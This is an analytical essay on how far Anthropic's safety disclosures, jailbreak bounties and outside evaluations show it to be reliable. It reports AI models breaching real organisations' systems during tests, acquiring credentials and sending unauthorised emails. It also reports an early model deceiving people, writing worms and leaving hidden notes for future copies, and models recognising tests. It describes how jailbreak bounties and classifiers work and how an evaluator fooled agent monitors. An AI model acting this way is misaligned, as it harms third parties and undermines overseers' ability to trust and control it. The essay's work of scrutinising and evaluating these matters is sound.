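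The result still mattered to Anthropic 17 months later, when it warned investors in its share prospectus about "behavior resembling blackmail", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. But the damage was limited because Anthropic published results in June 2025 showing that models from other leading developers behaved similarly. The tests also supported its long-standing argument that advanced AI is dangerous and needs careful developers, which helps it sell Claude to cautious customers. The disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic publishes unflattering test results, but weaker evidence that it would publish something that made it look worse than its rivals.

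### The disclosure of 30 July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. According to Anadolu Agency, the models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April.

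Anthropic didn't notice the incidents when they happened. It found them in a retrospective review after the discovery that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz uses this to criticize the August report, where Anthropic relies on its ability to notice when models misbehave.

The chance that at least one of the three incidents would have become public within a year anyway was probably better than even. The three organisations had their own systems to examine, the outside company knew about the environment, and the Hugging Face attack had just given everyone a reason to look. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. But an outsider who found one of the three incidents would have had much more trouble finding all of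 them and connecting them to a single mistake.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. Investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of its prospectus, so a company that cared only about profit would have had a strong reason to disclose the breaches within months. Early disclosure also let Anthropic describe them in its own words. The announcement is therefore fairly weak evidence of reliability, although Anthropic deserves credit for making it promptly.

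The disclosure was also incomplete. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office on 10 August, members of Congress demanded more information. Anthropic replied on 24 August, but Casar's office later released a second letter complaining that the company hadn't fully answered. The members still wanted to know which models and dates Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that there had been only three incidents. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth.

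Anthropic's account of the cause has also been contentious. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose list of grievances Mowshowitz reproduces, objects to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. Anthropic later backed away from that explanation.

### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic's August report contained its most revealing disclosure so far, though it got less attention than either of these. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. The report admitted that from May 2025 to April 2026 these had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to figures from the report published by The Next Web.

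An internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had the affected conversations searched by Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from people deliberately testing the models. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. It also raised its assessment of the biological and chemical risk in February from very low to low.

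Anthropic failed here to apply the ASL-3 protections everywhere, which counts against its record on the promise to maintain them. But it kept its promise to report such departures, even though outsiders were unlikely to discover this one. A contractor might have received a surprising answer, but could hardly have known that the filters were off for everyone. The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

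If 80% of reliable companies would have disclosed this and 30% to 40% of unreliable ones would have, the likelihood ratio is between 2 and 2.7. A reader who started at even odds would then be 67% to 73% confident that Anthropic is reliable. Both disclosure rates are guesses, but the rate for unreliable companies can't be much lower, because thousands of contractors and staff might one day have talked, and because Anthropic had fixed the problem four months before it told the public.

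The same report describes a less convincing case. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this access from an outside tip, so at least one person outside the company already knew.

### What publication cost

Anthropic hasn't said how much staff time the reports take. The August report is 186 pages long. If 20 people had worked on it full time for three months, at $1 million a year each including shares, it would have cost $5 million, or about 40 minutes of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Taking senior safety researchers away from other work matters more than the money, but Anthropic has to do much of the underlying analysis anyway to decide whether a model is fit to release.

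The reports also produce bad headlines. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, an account of the Opus 4.6 report, said the model had sent unauthorised emails and aggressively acquired login credentials. Any loss of customers from such coverage was too small to see in Anthropic's revenue, which rose by 46% between the second and third quarters of 2026, despite the July disclosure and the August report.

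Investors weren't put off either. A public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking came out the day before its shares began trading, and by 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The record share sale went ahead. Growth might have been even faster without the bad publicity, but nobody can measure that.

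Legal exposure is the hardest cost to estimate and could be the largest. A plaintiff can use a written admission that a model broke into someone's systems. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had hacked third parties, and that one of them had gained administrator access and read a person's private information. It warned that such behaviour could bring litigation and harm its finances. SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) adds a warning that the models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

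Claims from three organisations that suffered limited damage might cost from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars. Government action could cost far more. At the third quarter's rate, an order that stopped all sales for a week would cost about $1.3 billion. But a breach creates most of this exposure whether or not the company announces it. Disclosure adds to the exposure only by making a lawsuit or an investigation more likely, and it avoids the penalty Anthropic might have faced for concealment.

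When a critic questioned Anthropic's commitment to safety, Amodei replied with a list of steps the company had taken, including its extensive reports and system cards. Mowshowitz agrees that those steps had substantial costs. The reports seem to have cost a few million dollars in staff time and carried a moderate legal risk. After subtracting the benefits to the company, the net cost is lower and may even be negative.

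### Self-assessment, redaction and a reputation for candour

Candour has done Anthropic little net harm, partly because it has earned the company goodwill. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports, but the August one improved his view of the company even though it was full of bad news. He had expected mistakes at least as serious, and hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He said his improved view depended on the company not silently omitting the worst.

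Readers can't check that condition. Anthropic chooses the tests, rates the risk, decides what to remove and can change the standard. In May 2026 it changed its threshold for novel biological weapons from models that "significantly help" an attacker to ones that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August it concluded that its models might give some attackers significant help but didn't meet the new threshold.

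To test its own candour, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes the model judged the section candid and largely faithful, but found one part more reassuring than the full record supported. It objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, one of the most informative about how its models behave, when the company could have described it less specifically.

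Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but left out the incident. A model reviewing its own developer is not an independent auditor, so its general approval means little. Its specific complaint is more useful, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to publish it. The complaint confirms that the public version lacks evidence relevant to the central question, and the company's own rating can't replace that evidence.

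The reports are harder to dismiss as public relations because their conclusions do not always favour Anthropic. The sabotage rating was very low in the pilot and for Opus 4.6, then rose to low in August after senior staff had argued on both sides. The rise followed incidents that were already public, so keeping the old rating would have been embarrassing. Anthropic also corrected the biological rating for February, which is better evidence because almost nobody outside the company knew that it was wrong.

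### Disclosure laws

Anthropic must now publish much of what it once published by choice. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

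The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Anthropic signed the accompanying code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models report on the models' risks and safeguards to the EU's AI Office. Developers publish summaries only where that is needed to manage the risks. The EU's penalties are more serious than California's, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

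A system card from 2024 or early 2025 is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's character than one from 2026. Neither set of rules applied when the company published the blackmail results, but both did by the time of the first Risk Report, and even a company with no interest in safety would then have had to prepare much of the same material. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic still stands out because no other leading developer explains in a structured way why it goes ahead with a model.

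The laws don't require some of the most damaging disclosures. SB 53 makes developers report "critical safety incidents", but the definition mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic harm, so it probably didn't cover the July breaches. It also doesn't clearly require a public account of filters that failed without any known harm. But the ban on misleading statements gives Anthropic a reason to correct a risk rating it knows to be wrong, so the February correction is slightly weaker evidence of its reliability than it would have been a year earlier.

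Anthropic helped bring about this change by supporting SB 53. In doing so it gave up some of its freedom to stop publishing, though the burden was smaller for Anthropic than for rivals that published less. More recently, Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting. According to *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души*, a Bulgarian summary of Politico's reporting, the bill would still require transparency reports for new frontier models.

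Anthropic also made a new promise in its 2026 Public Benefit Report to publish such a report every year (Anthropic, 2026). This goes beyond Delaware law, which requires public benefit corporations to report on their stated purpose only every two years, and only to their shareholders. Anthropic's next report is due in 2027.

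## Bounties for breaking the safeguards

Since August 2024, Anthropic has publicly offered to pay people for breaking its safeguards. It makes the offer through HackerOne, a platform where companies reward hackers for reporting flaws. The money gives outsiders a reason to look for failures, whereas Anthropic, which writes its own risk reports, has an interest in concluding that its safeguards work.

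### What the bounties pay for

An ordinary bug bounty rewards people for finding flaws in software, such as a way to read another customer's data. Anthropic runs one, but as of May 2026 its policy excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce something its safeguards should block. Engineers can usually fix a software flaw and confirm the fix, but a jailbreak may extract a little forbidden information or a lot, and blocking one approach may leave similar ones open. A jailbreak bounty therefore needs a list of forbidden questions and a way to score the answers.

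Anthropic mainly wants universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that these are the most dangerous because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs detailed, reliable help with most of them. In their simplified model, an attacker without a universal jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten steps and the chances are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6%. The real figure would be higher, since people can try again or look things up elsewhere, but the argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is sound.

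The safeguards under attack are mostly Anthropic's classifiers. In the first version, one classifier screened the user's request and another screened Claude's answer as it was generated, stopping it if it became dangerous. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow and what to block. For instance, the list might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A stricter setting blocks more attacks but also blocks more requests from legitimate users.

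### Two early tests

In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024), Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system it had not yet released. It had promised the White House a year earlier that it would offer bounties or similar rewards, but had not committed to a deadline or minimum sum. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Anthropic said it had already been running a smaller, invitation-only scheme.

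Sharma and colleagues reported the results in January 2025. Anthropic had invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Over two months, they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic used the low end of that range for its headline claim of "over 3,000" hours.

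None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine contained more than six answers that met this standard. Awards rose with the number of questions answered, so Anthropic paid $95,000 even though nobody found a universal jailbreak.

This success has two caveats. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold it. Also, one report at first appeared to be universal, but Anthropic traced it to an installation error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't count this against the classifiers, but a real attacker could still have exploited the error.

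In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to break the safeguards on a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to pass eight levels by getting the model to answer one question about chemical weapons at each level. On 3 February, Anthropic promised in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) to announce any successes and the general results. Two days later it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

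The system held for five days. By the end of the week four entrants had passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. Anthropic counted 339 participants, apparently including only people who got past the first question, and about 3,700 hours of effort. It published the results on 13 February, three days after the contest closed, and announced $55,000 in payments to the four, $25,000 more than it had offered.

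Anthropic kept its promise here, and it named the winners, who could have objected if it had paid them less than it promised or misdescribed what they did. But the disclosure is weak evidence about the company's character, because Anthropic could hardly have hidden the result of a public contest from its winners.

### How the findings changed the classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic raised the maximum award to $25,000 for an invitation-only test of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). When the test ended, it moved the participants to a new bounty covering Claude Opus 4. Its 22 May update did not report any results or payments.

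*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) probably includes some of the results. It describes attacks on four successive systems, the first of which protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight questions | Running cost (first system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
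|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The attacks on the first system exposed a weakness in judging questions and answers separately, so Anthropic built a classifier that reads each answer alongside the question. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run. The next system therefore used a first check that takes little compute on everything, and a more intensive one on whatever looked suspicious. In the production version, the first check uses signals already inside Claude and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second.

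These changes are good evidence that Anthropic uses what the testers find. There is weaker evidence that the production version is harder to break than the first system. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. They found one. If the rate had not changed and the discoveries were independent, a result that low would happen about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the questions and the award structure in the meantime.

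Cunningham and colleagues report another unfavourable result in a footnote. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic could have left this out, and few readers would have known. If 80% of reliable companies and 50% of unreliable ones would have included it, a reader who started at even odds would be about 62% confident that Anthropic is reliable. The 80% and 50% are guesses, and disclosing the result was less risky because the footnote is obscure.

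The bounty is now permanent. Under the March 2026 terms in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to the protections on Anthropic's latest and most advanced model, so the programme should extend to new models, such as Opus 5, without a separate announcement.

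### Fable 5 and the jailbreak outside the bounty

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that went only to trusted partners. An external bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5's classifiers, according to SecurityWeek.

Three days after the launch, the US government placed both models under export controls. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

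Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed nothing unusual, since much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, had read the government's report and took a similar view, telling The Atlantic that this was the model "working as intended" for defensive work (quoted in Willison, 2026). She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, though it had given her the report.

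Anthropic nevertheless trained another classifier, which it says blocks the method in more than 99% of cases. It admitted that the new classifier would block more harmless coding requests. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new protections and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

The company then opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also drafting a severity scale for these jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft, Anthropic gives each jailbreak an overall rating from 0 to 4, based on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily an attacker could obtain it. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish-language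 security blog El lado del mal, welcomed the scale because many researchers measure jailbreaks only against standard lists of blocked prompts.

A jailbreak that adds no capability gets an overall rating of 0, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon method, the method would probably be rated 0, even though it led to the suspension of two models. A shared scale might have helped Anthropic make its case to the government in June, but the company has an obvious interest in where the thresholds are set.

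Anthropic still investigates some claims itself. When a researcher said publicly that he had jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from other models and that the rest contained only general information, according to SecurityWeek editor Kovacs. A bounty doesn't settle disputes like this unless someone outside Anthropic can examine the evidence.

### What the bounties cost, and what the safeguards cost

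The two totals that Anthropic has published are tiny beside its revenue:

| Payment | Revenue it is compared with | Time Anthropic took to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| $95,000 for the first classifier test | $386 million in 2024 | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| $55,000 for the public contest | $4.59 billion in 2025 | About 6 minutes |
| $35,000, the maximum award since March 2026 | $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About 16 seconds |

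The later bounties were probably also small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Even if Anthropic had paid $35,000 for each of the 21 high-risk vulnerabilities in the 2026 paper, the total would be $735,000, or about 84 minutes of its 2025 revenue. Staff time and administration would add to that, but Anthropic also gets useful testing in return. In the first test, it paid about $20 per hour of estimated effort, excluding nearly $3,000 for completing surveys. The same hours at a hypothetical $100 an hour would have cost $472,000. So a company with no interest in safety might run the bounty just to save money on testing.

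A publicised failure can cost much more than a bounty payout. Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. If the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had reduced revenue by only 1% for 19 days, it would have cost about $24 million, or 160 times the two published payouts combined. Nobody outside the company knows the real loss, and many customers could have switched to an older Claude model, which would have reduced it. The loss isn't a cost of running a bounty, because the jailbreak came from outside the programme, but it is a commercial reason to pay people to report jailbreaks privately.

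Running the classifiers is a larger and more deliberate sacrifice. Sharma and colleagues' improved version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, or nearly $24 million for every $100 million spent. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million conversations, though the increase wasn't statistically significant in their sample. The production version is much cheaper. If its predecessor also added 23.7%, it adds about 0.8%, or $830,000 per $100 million. Keeping the protections running was therefore better evidence of Anthropic's priorities in 2025 than it is now.

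Fable 5's cybersecurity filters are a more recent example. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it expected this to frustrate users. SecurityWeek reported that Fable 5 handed over to the less capable Opus 4.8 in at most 5% of sessions. Some of those requests were presumably dangerous, and the customers still got an answer from a good model. Still, the filters gave security professionals a reason to try a competitor, and Anthropic chose to set them this way before the government intervened. The extra blocking it added in June is weaker evidence of its reliability, because the company needed to get its models back on sale.

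### Rivals, secrecy and pay

OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that the company also runs occasional private campaigns, including ones on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's main programme requires an application too, so the two companies' approaches are closer than their public rules suggest. OpenAI also uses a two-stage filter for biological content. Anthropic stands out for starting early, keeping a permanent programme and holding a contest open to anyone, but by 2026 a jailbreak bounty alone hardly distinguishes it from OpenAI.

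The criticism that the bounties are too narrow is fair. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the first test set a single universal jailbreak as its goal, because a partial one could still expose worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial successes, which partly answers him, but its headline result counted only complete ones. The Amazon episode supports Willison's point, since a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor led to its best models going offline. The permanent programme is also limited to biological threats, whereas the 2024 one also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and cybersecurity. People who attack the classifiers on the live model also won't discover that the classifiers are switched off elsewhere, as happened for 11 months on the platforms Anthropic's contractors used.

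When pay is low, a failure to find jailbreaks is weaker evidence that the safeguards work. An average of $20 an hour, with no guarantee of earning anything, is unlikely to attract many of the people best able to break the system. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that participants might find stronger attacks with enough incentive. The maximum award has more than doubled since 2024, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown more than a hundredfold. The company could offer $1 million for a universal jailbreak, which is less than eight minutes of its revenue.

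The confidentiality terms are harder to judge. Participants in the permanent programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't discuss a jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even after the company has fixed it. In its software bounty, by contrast, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish once it has agreed the timing. The difference is reasonable because a technique for extracting weapons information could remain dangerous after a fix, perhaps on other companies' models. But the agreement also protects Anthropic from embarrassment, and the company decides at its sole discretion whether a report earns an award. Publishing regular figures for reports received, awards paid and time taken to fix each problem would let outsiders check how it uses that discretion without helping attackers.

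## Outside evaluation before release

Outside evaluators can sometimes see how Anthropic trained a model or why it decided to release it, while people who enter a bounty can attack the model's safeguards but can't see either of these things. Anthropic has let several organisations test its models or check its reasoning, and since October 2026 six people from METR have worked inside the company. Most of this work went beyond what Anthropic had promised in the RSP, and most of it happened after the models were on sale.

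### What the RSP promises

In March 2023, six months before its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate the capabilities and safety of its models. According to the changelog in the current policy, version 2.0 added input from external experts on the company's assessments of capabilities and safeguards, and version 3.0 introduced external review of risk reports. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each part. None of these versions gives an outsider the power to stop a release.

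A review is compulsory only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses its threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. No review appears to have been compulsory so far, so Anthropic has neither kept nor broken this promise. The trust could have requested a review of the August 2026 report but hadn't done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it. He would like it to request one next time.

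The rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. Reviewers need experience with dangerous capabilities and must know how tests can give misleading results. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic can pay reviewers a fee, but it should avoid those whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

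Reviewers get the report within a week of when the board and the trust get it, and Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before reviewers get it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but hasn't promised this.

The terms on access are better. Anthropic can withhold a passage from reviewers only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because it is sensitive. Reviewers must not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture and size, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version are justified.

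These terms would allow a serious review, but Anthropic has promised one only in rare circumstances. It defends this by saying that no well-established organisations do such work. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage them to form.

### What separates scrutiny from courtesy

Six questions help to show how much an outside evaluation can achieve:

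- Do the evaluators start before the company decides to release the model?
- How long do they have?
- Can they test the model without its safeguards and see internal evidence?
- Can they publish without the company's permission?
- Who pays them?
- Could a bad result change or stop the release?

Internal evidence matters because models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a test in which doing too well would lead to some of its knowledge being removed. In one version, the model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation 33% of the time, according to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*. An evaluator who sees only the answers could mistake good behaviour during a test for good behaviour in general.

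The main cases differ widely in timing, access and control over publication:

| Evaluation | Timing | What the outsiders could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Before release | An unfinished version of the model | Anthropic, in its system card |
| OpenAI on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 2025 | After release | The public models, with some safeguards relaxed | OpenAI |
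| METR on the pilot sabotage report, 2025 | After release | The unredacted report, an internal critique and staff | METR, apart from confidential material |
| METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | After release | Redacted passages, an internal critique and written answers | METR, apart from confidential material |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, on the August 2026 risk report | After release | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic, which must approve the review |
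| METR's embedded team, from October 2026 | Continuous | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR, apart from narrow redactions |

Payment is harder to compare because the terms are rarely public. METR has said it takes no money from companies for evaluating them, though companies have given it free model access and computing credits.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of the model. Apollo found that it deceived people at very high rates when doing so would help it reach a goal. The model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

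Anthropic published the advice in the system card. It blamed the behaviour mainly on the early version's readiness to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It said later training had largely fixed this, and that in its own tests the final model behaved about as well as other models on the market. But it didn't ask Apollo to test the final version, explaining that Apollo had mostly confirmed what Anthropic's staff already knew and that they could easily measure the underlying problem in other ways.

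Anthropic changed the model after the version Apollo tested, though it says it would have made the changes anyway. Apollo never got to say whether the changes worked. A second round of tests would have shown that Anthropic was much more willing to let an outsider affect the launch.

Publishing Apollo's advice is better evidence of reliability. Anthropic controlled the system card and could have summarised the findings in milder terms. Instead, it published a sentence that was bound to make headlines on launch day. This was less risky than it looks, because the advice was about a version that Anthropic never sold.

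### The exchange with OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models using their own safety evaluations and published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user's instructions conflicted with them. The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. They also refused to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, so they gave few wrong answers but were less useful.

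OpenAI didn't depend on Anthropic for income, and as a competitor it had a reason to look for faults. But each company knew the other was about to publish results about its models, so both had a reason to be polite. The Claude models had been on sale since May, so the findings could influence only later versions. The exchange is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular, because OpenAI accepted the same risk at the same time.

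### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR had access to far more information when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For the 2025 pilot sabotage report, it received the unredacted text and an unredacted draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. This was the most access METR had ever had in an evaluation. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

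METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report came out on 12 March 2026, a month after the report. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with another draft critique, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. PulseAugur, a news aggregator with machine-written summaries, reports that METR considered the risk low but wanted deeper analysis. METR was concerned that the model might have recognised some tests and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

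Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) assessed the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. The review therefore appears to have improved the published case for the model's safety, but only after customers had access to the model.

METR was more critical of the section on automated research in the February risk report. It found that the section didn't support its conclusion, and it objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR (2026) again published two reviews, one of the existing report and one that accounted for the changes it expected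 Anthropic to make.

Those reviews came out in May, more than two months after the report. They covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, although Anthropic had a stronger model by then, Claude Mythos Preview. Even an excellent outside review can leave out the newest model if it takes longer than the gap between releases.

### Working inside the company

METR had worked inside Anthropic before the company promised to embed anyone. According to METR's June 2026 progress report (METR, 2026), one of its researchers spent weeks there testing the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the same attack would be very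 hard for current models, which do much of their thinking in text that monitors can read.

METR also ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents might cause harm inside the companies that build them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine private evidence. According to METR, each company could decide which of its private evidence to make public, but none had editorial control. Anthropic deserves credit for taking part, but three competitors accepted the same terms.

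Several other organisations have tested the 2026 models or assessed the risks they pose. SecureBio published a pilot review of the February report before starting on the August one. Anthropic also gives government institutes in the United States and Britain access to its systems for ongoing testing. It suspended external cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 after its models breached real systems during tests.

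### The pledge to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay setting out three steps for slowing AI development. Anthropic would take only one on its own. For that step, it promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to its systems, according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, also described the access as permanent.

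OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea and said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The pledge came three days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and could expect good publicity from a prominent safety measure.

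Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share architectural details if they are important enough and sharing them is approved internally. The six evaluators are bound by confidentiality agreements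 and work separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's approval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR promised to describe the scope and limits of its access in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Readers can therefore learn whether the arrangement works as advertised.

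METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who get less information but can still publish without permission. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face and is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture partners with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies, so Faculty will find it harder than METR to show that it is independent.

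Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the evaluators will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz, or roughly 880 for each embedded evaluator.

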